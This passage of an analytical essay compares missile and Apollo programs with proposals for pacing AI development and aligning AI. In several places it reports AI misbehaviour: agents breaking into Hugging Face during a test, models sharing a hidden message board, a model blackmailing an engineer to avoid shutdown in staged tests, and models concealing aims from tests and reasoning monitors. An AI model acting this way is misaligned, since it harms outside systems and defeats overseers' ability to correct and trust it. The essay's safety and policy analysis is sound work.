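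Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a cap but also warn that a company could cheat by making its model look worse than it is. For example, a model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, however able it was. Auditors would notice a trick that crude but might miss subtler ones.

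The other problem is what they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during the cap, and a company could use them all at once when it ended. With Ivanov's ratio, a year-long cap followed by full catch-up would produce roughly half a year of normal progress in one jump. Alignment researchers would have a year to study weaker models, then much less time to adapt to stronger ones. Larsen and colleagues think the extra time is usually worth it, and would also limit research into pretraining methods to shrink the jump. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a cap on perplexity alone would come too late.

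Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, writing that developers must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. His figures also weaken the case for limiting computing power instead of loss. He reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. According to Lorica's summary of the objections, a cap on loss would push companies to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better ways to train.

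Other proposals would limit what companies do with their computers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate capabilities work, which would be restricted, from narrow safety research, which would not. They would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as safety, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it. This is the only one of these plans that deliberately lets alignment work continue at full speed while capabilities slow down, but it relies heavily on a boundary that Westover and Sheffield admit is fuzzy.

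As a preliminary step, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check these measurements. Had OpenAI published how it divided its computing power, outsiders could have seen within months whether it was keeping its promise to the Superalignment team.

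Getting the companies to agree is a separate difficulty. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to employees three proposals that the industry has discussed. The publication expects OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one. A limit also needs a condition for lifting it. Developers can use perplexity to measure capabilities, but METR's reviews suggest that they have no comparable measure for alignment.

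## Which lessons carry over to alignment

The missile programs could overlap their work because engineers could measure the result they wanted, see most failures, survive them and repair the hardware afterwards. They also started with parts that already worked. The Navy lacked some of these conditions when its Polaris warheads went bad in storage, and alignment researchers lack more of them.

### Comparing the conditions

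For Atlas engineers, success meant landing the nose cone within a few miles of a chosen point, and instruments showed whether it had landed there. In 1960 officials' estimates of the missile's reliability ranged from zero to nearly 80 percent, but more launches would settle that disagreement. Alignment researchers can count how often a model misbehaves on a test, and recent Claude models score perfectly on one such test. But a model may do well because it has learned the test or recognizes it, whereas a missile flies the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Researchers at Anthropic have written that they are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and that "it's even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded".

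Most Atlas failures were also easy to see, and the test range contained most of the damage. A lot of AI misbehavior is like that. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But part of the problem had stayed hidden for months. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models OpenAI was training had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that OpenAI found out only after the break-in.

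The W47, the Polaris warhead that often would not have exploded, is the best warning about hidden failures. Routine flight tests could not reveal the fault, a corroded safing device, because the missiles carried no live warheads, and the one live warhead that was flown worked. A model could likewise behave well in every situation developers can stage and badly in one they cannot. All copies of a model have the same weights, so they would all have the fault. The alignment problem is worse in one respect, because a model, unlike a safing device, could learn to pass an inspection. Technicians found the corrosion by checking whether stored warheads would arm. The nearest equivalent for a model is to examine its internal activity, and the tools for that are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

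Retrofitting is the one condition that looks better for AI than for missiles. Convair had to send people to a dozen bases, while an AI company can update the model on its own servers for every user at once. But it can't recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied, or undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's systems. A capable model might also resist correction, as Claude Opus 4 did in staged tests where it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

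The deployed Atlas is a warning about the more ordinary kind of failure, in which a system works well for the people who built it and worse for everyone else. Anthropic had a similar problem when chat-based alignment training stopped being enough for models that acted as agents. The Air Force fixed much of the Atlas problem in about a year, and AI companies can probably fix this kind of fault too, if somebody notices it and the damage in the meantime is tolerable.

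Titan was good insurance against a collapse of Atlas's tank because it had a different structure. AI developers also use several methods together, training a model to behave, testing it, reading its written reasoning and monitoring its internal activity. But a model that had learned to conceal its aims could get past both the tests and the review of its reasoning, so those two checks are more like the Air Force's two nose cones, which relied on the same principle. Monitoring internal activity is probably more independent, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Having several companies helps less than it would if their methods differed, because they all pretrain models on text and then apply reinforcement learning.

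The last condition before inheritance is an authority able to stop work. Schriever's program seldom stopped, and it lost a missile after refusing a delay of about a month for better pumps. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay.

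Apollo 1 shows that such authority can exist on paper and still fail. The rehearsal in which three astronauts died went ahead without the sign-off that NASA's rules required, and its planners had not classed it as hazardous. The Hugging Face break-in resembles Apollo 1 more than the other two cases, because in both the harm came from a test, before the system was in its intended use. People who plan to make AI safe by testing it thoroughly before release are also assuming that the testing itself is safe.

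### Whether money and urgency could compress alignment

By 1954 Atlas's designers could draw on a tested family of engines, a tank that had flown, and centuries of mechanics and chemistry. People who compare alignment to rocketry disagree mostly about how much tested technology and established science alignment has to build on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue published by his research institute, MIRI, is the best-known argument that the foundation is missing. It takes place in a world with airplanes but without Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso, who trusts the engineers, assumes that a pilot can point a spaceplane at the Moon and correct the course on the way. Beth works on what look like useless puzzles, such as how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The reader recognizes this as an orbit and knows that reaching the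 Moon requires understanding orbits. Beth agrees that a real rocket will need steering, but she argues that the pilot needs to know roughly what path to steer along, and that without the theory the chance of arriving is about zero.

The dialogue shows why abstract research might matter, but it is not evidence that alignment depends on such research. Newton published his laws more than two centuries before Goddard's first rocket, so nobody ever tried to reach the Moon without them. Theory also could not solve the problems of combustion, which rocket engineers had to work out by trial and error. Alignment could resemble navigation, in which case Yudkowsky is right, or combustion, in which case researchers will solve much of it by experiment. Recent training results look more like combustion, since researchers found what worked by trying it. But combustion engineers could learn from hundreds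 of explosions, and alignment researchers may not be able to fail that often.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, is more careful about what the theory alone would have achieved. A Moon program starting in 1930 would have had the basic science but almost nothing specific to rockets. In 1800 people could have guessed only vaguely which subjects would matter, and in 1400 they would first have had to invent systematic science. The post mixes up its programs a little, since the heat-resistant tiles it describes belonged to the Space Shuttle. It also does not say which of these dates alignment has reached, only that "we have some of the basis, but are missing so much". A planner therefore cannot tell from the post whether extra money would speed up alignment, as it would have sped up the Moon landing in 1930, or achieve nothing, as in 1400.

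Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a national AI program modeled on Apollo and funded on a similar scale. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. They chose Apollo mainly because it was civilian and open and so earned public trust. Safety and security research is one of the program's seven parts. They also want the government to fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with one of them, and some of that money might fund a backup alignment method that would fail for different reasons. They draw on Apollo for its openness and scale but say little about timing. Apollo kept its timetable partly because NASA had ordered the F-1 engine two years before Kennedy set the deadline.

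Money seems to speed up work that people can already describe. In 1954 the Air Force could list the parts Atlas lacked and had a test for each. Some alignment work is similar, since companies know how to pay for better security, monitoring of every training run and larger sets of training examples. Urgency would probably get these done sooner. But nobody can write a similar specification for determining whether a model is aligned, so nobody knows how many people or computers that would take.

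This helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI systems helping with the safety research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favors a much greater slowdown. Many years of delay would be very expensive for the company Amodei runs. Neither can cite a precedent. The Anthropic researchers' own view, that a definitive solution "could easily take many years", is closer to Lifland's.

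*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much computing power might reduce the risk of catastrophe. It models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If developing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts that to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point, so in this model extra computing power helps safety research much more than extra time does. The starting probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, and the model also assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge, which is the point in doubt. Gan does find, however, that committing the computing power before anyone knows which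 safety methods will work does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

AI systems that do alignment research might change this, and no rocket program had anything like them. But if these systems might be misaligned, people have to check their work, and checking may be the slowest part. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes how Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this as a potential risk.

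### The rework formula when a loss is permanent

The earlier formula, *S* > *p* × *R*, weighs the months that overlap saves against the months a program can expect to lose to redesigns. It assumes that the program survives them. To allow for a disaster that ends everything, add a term:

*S* > *p* × *R* + *q* × *L*

Here *q* is how much overlap raises the chance of a permanent disaster, compared with waiting, and *L* is the loss from such a disaster, in months of benefits that people would never get. In the earlier invented example of familiar technology, overlap gained 18 months on average, so it is still worth doing only if *q* is below 18 / *L*.

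| Size of the permanent loss | Largest extra risk worth taking to gain 18 months |
| --- | --- |
| 100 years of benefits | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| 1,000 years | 0.15%, or 1 in 670 |
| 10,000 years | 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700 |
| No upper limit | None |

If the possible loss has no upper limit, the time saved no longer affects the choice, and the safer plan is better however slow it is. The safer plan may not be to wait, because *q* is the risk of going ahead minus the risk of waiting. If a careful company waits while a careless one finishes first, waiting could be more dangerous, and *q* would be negative. Atlas's planners reasoned similarly when they accepted unreliable missiles rather than risk a Soviet lead.

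Pausing AI development may also cause a permanent loss. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy thinks AI progress depends on investors' momentum, which would not return after a pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of stopping too much is tiny compared with the danger of stopping too little, and that people would be unlikely to forget such a promising technology.

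The history of spaceflight gives wolajacy some support, since nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. But AI has many paying customers, unlike the Moon landings. A pause would also have to last forever to count as an unlimited loss, and wolajacy's argument shows only that restarting would be hard. Grace's argument for preferring the lower risk is stronger, but it does not show that a pause by one company or country would be the lower-risk option.

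### Overlap as a necessity

Amodei thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Missile engineers similarly could not learn how an Atlas flew without building one.

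Rocket companies still work this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (2023) discusses a SpaceX rocket that blew up that spring before reaching orbit. The rocket damaged property but apparently hurt nobody, and the company could repair the launch pad and try again. As long as AI failures are similarly limited and recoverable, it would be foolish not to learn from them.

The argument justifies less overlap than the companies practice. Schriever needed a production line to supply test missiles, but he did not need missiles on alert to learn from test flights. Similarly, researchers need capable models to study, but they don't need companies to release those models to the public or use them to build successors. Sometimes older models are enough, since Anthropic's researchers found useful training methods on them. Companies can answer that customers pay for the research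 and that wide use exposes faults no laboratory would find. The Pentagon said the same about weapons in the field and was partly right, but that supports releasing models on a small scale first.

Amodei no longer thinks unrestrained overlap is safe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

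### Alignment first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers will have to succeed on the first AI system capable of overpowering humanity, and that everything they learn beforehand will come from systems too weak to do so. They compare the job to building a space probe, which engineers cannot reach once it has launched. This adds a point missing from *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which explains why engineers would fail without theory. A rocket that misses the Moon harms almost nobody, so the dialogue doesn't explain why they couldn't keep trying until they learned.

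The usual reply is that developers can still learn a lot before the one decisive attempt, because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. This holds up well for faults that grow gradually. It is weaker for a fault that appears only when a model could actually get away with misbehaving, because weaker models never face that situation. METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so that finding is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

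An alignment-first plan runs into more trouble. Without a measure of alignment, nobody can say when the first stage is finished, whereas under "fly before buy" testing ended when the Air Corps approved the Y-model. "Fly before buy" also allowed prototypes, so even a strict alignment-first sequence would include building capable models to test. Testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test.

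Every serious developer would also have to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to seek an agreement with China, and resume as slowly as the competition allowed if the talks failed.

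In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a pause that a single company could try. The company would stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. Defining the pause in terms of its own teams and projects would avoid much of the difficulty of writing rules for everyone. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. Still, the proposal greatly weakens the objection that one company's pause would simply hand the lead to someone else.

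### Overlap behind gates

The third position is that alignment and capabilities should advance together, but that capabilities should be held back at set points until there is evidence to proceed. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have all leading developers pause certain work when tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In his current version, Amodei calls for US legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. He would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

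A separate rule would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year |
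| Waiting 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days |

The first estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and refers to the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. For the two waiting periods, Lifland measures the delay until AI can do all AI research work, and for the pretraining run, the delay until dangerous capabilities arrive. These numbers depend on an uncertain model of future progress, but their order is believable. Stopping one training run for six weeks gains so little because research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later with better methods. Similarly, delaying a job in a PERT network hardly moves the finish date if other work can overtake that job.

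Apollo is the most popular model for gates, and the essay on Apollo and AI evaluation makes the fullest case for using it. It proposes that an independent body with the power to halt progress should review each new level of capability, and that outside evaluators should get at least sixty working days with a model. It also warns against repeating what happened before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, when seals on its boosters had eroded on earlier flights and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The warning applies well to AI, since a series of releases without a disaster can make thin testing seem adequate.

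NASA skipped steps and relaxed a milestone to keep Apollo on schedule, contrary to the essay's account. Mueller abolished stage-by-stage testing, and NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V after one success and one failure, although Mueller's own memo had asked for two successes. After the fire, NASA halted crewed flights for twenty months, not the whole program, and kept launching rockets without people. This makes Apollo a better precedent for gates than the essay suggests, because NASA held back the step that could kill someone and let the rest of the work go on.

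Whether AI companies could do the same depends on the evidence available at the gate. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. Gates need all three, and risk evaluation may be the hardest to supply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could one day enforce a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Risk just under that ceiling every month would add up to about 11 percent over a year, and nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point. The group warns that the scheme would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out competently.

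Gates are therefore most useful against failures like the deployed Atlas and Apollo 1, where records, tests and an independent reviewer could have caught the trouble in time. They protect much less against a fault like the W47's, which would pass the gate. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Amodei relies on operational excellence and moderate caution. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doesn't expect them to be enough for superintelligence.

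Reviewers will often have to decide on inconclusive evidence. Before NASA put a crew on the Saturn V, engineers had reproduced the pipe failure that spoiled the previous flight. AI developers can seldom explain a model's behavior that well. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable with current risk assessment, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies. The rule for doubtful cases therefore matters a great deal. Atlas's managers kept flying with pumps they knew were suspect, while von Braun held up the Saturn V for weeks because Dieter Grau had doubts.
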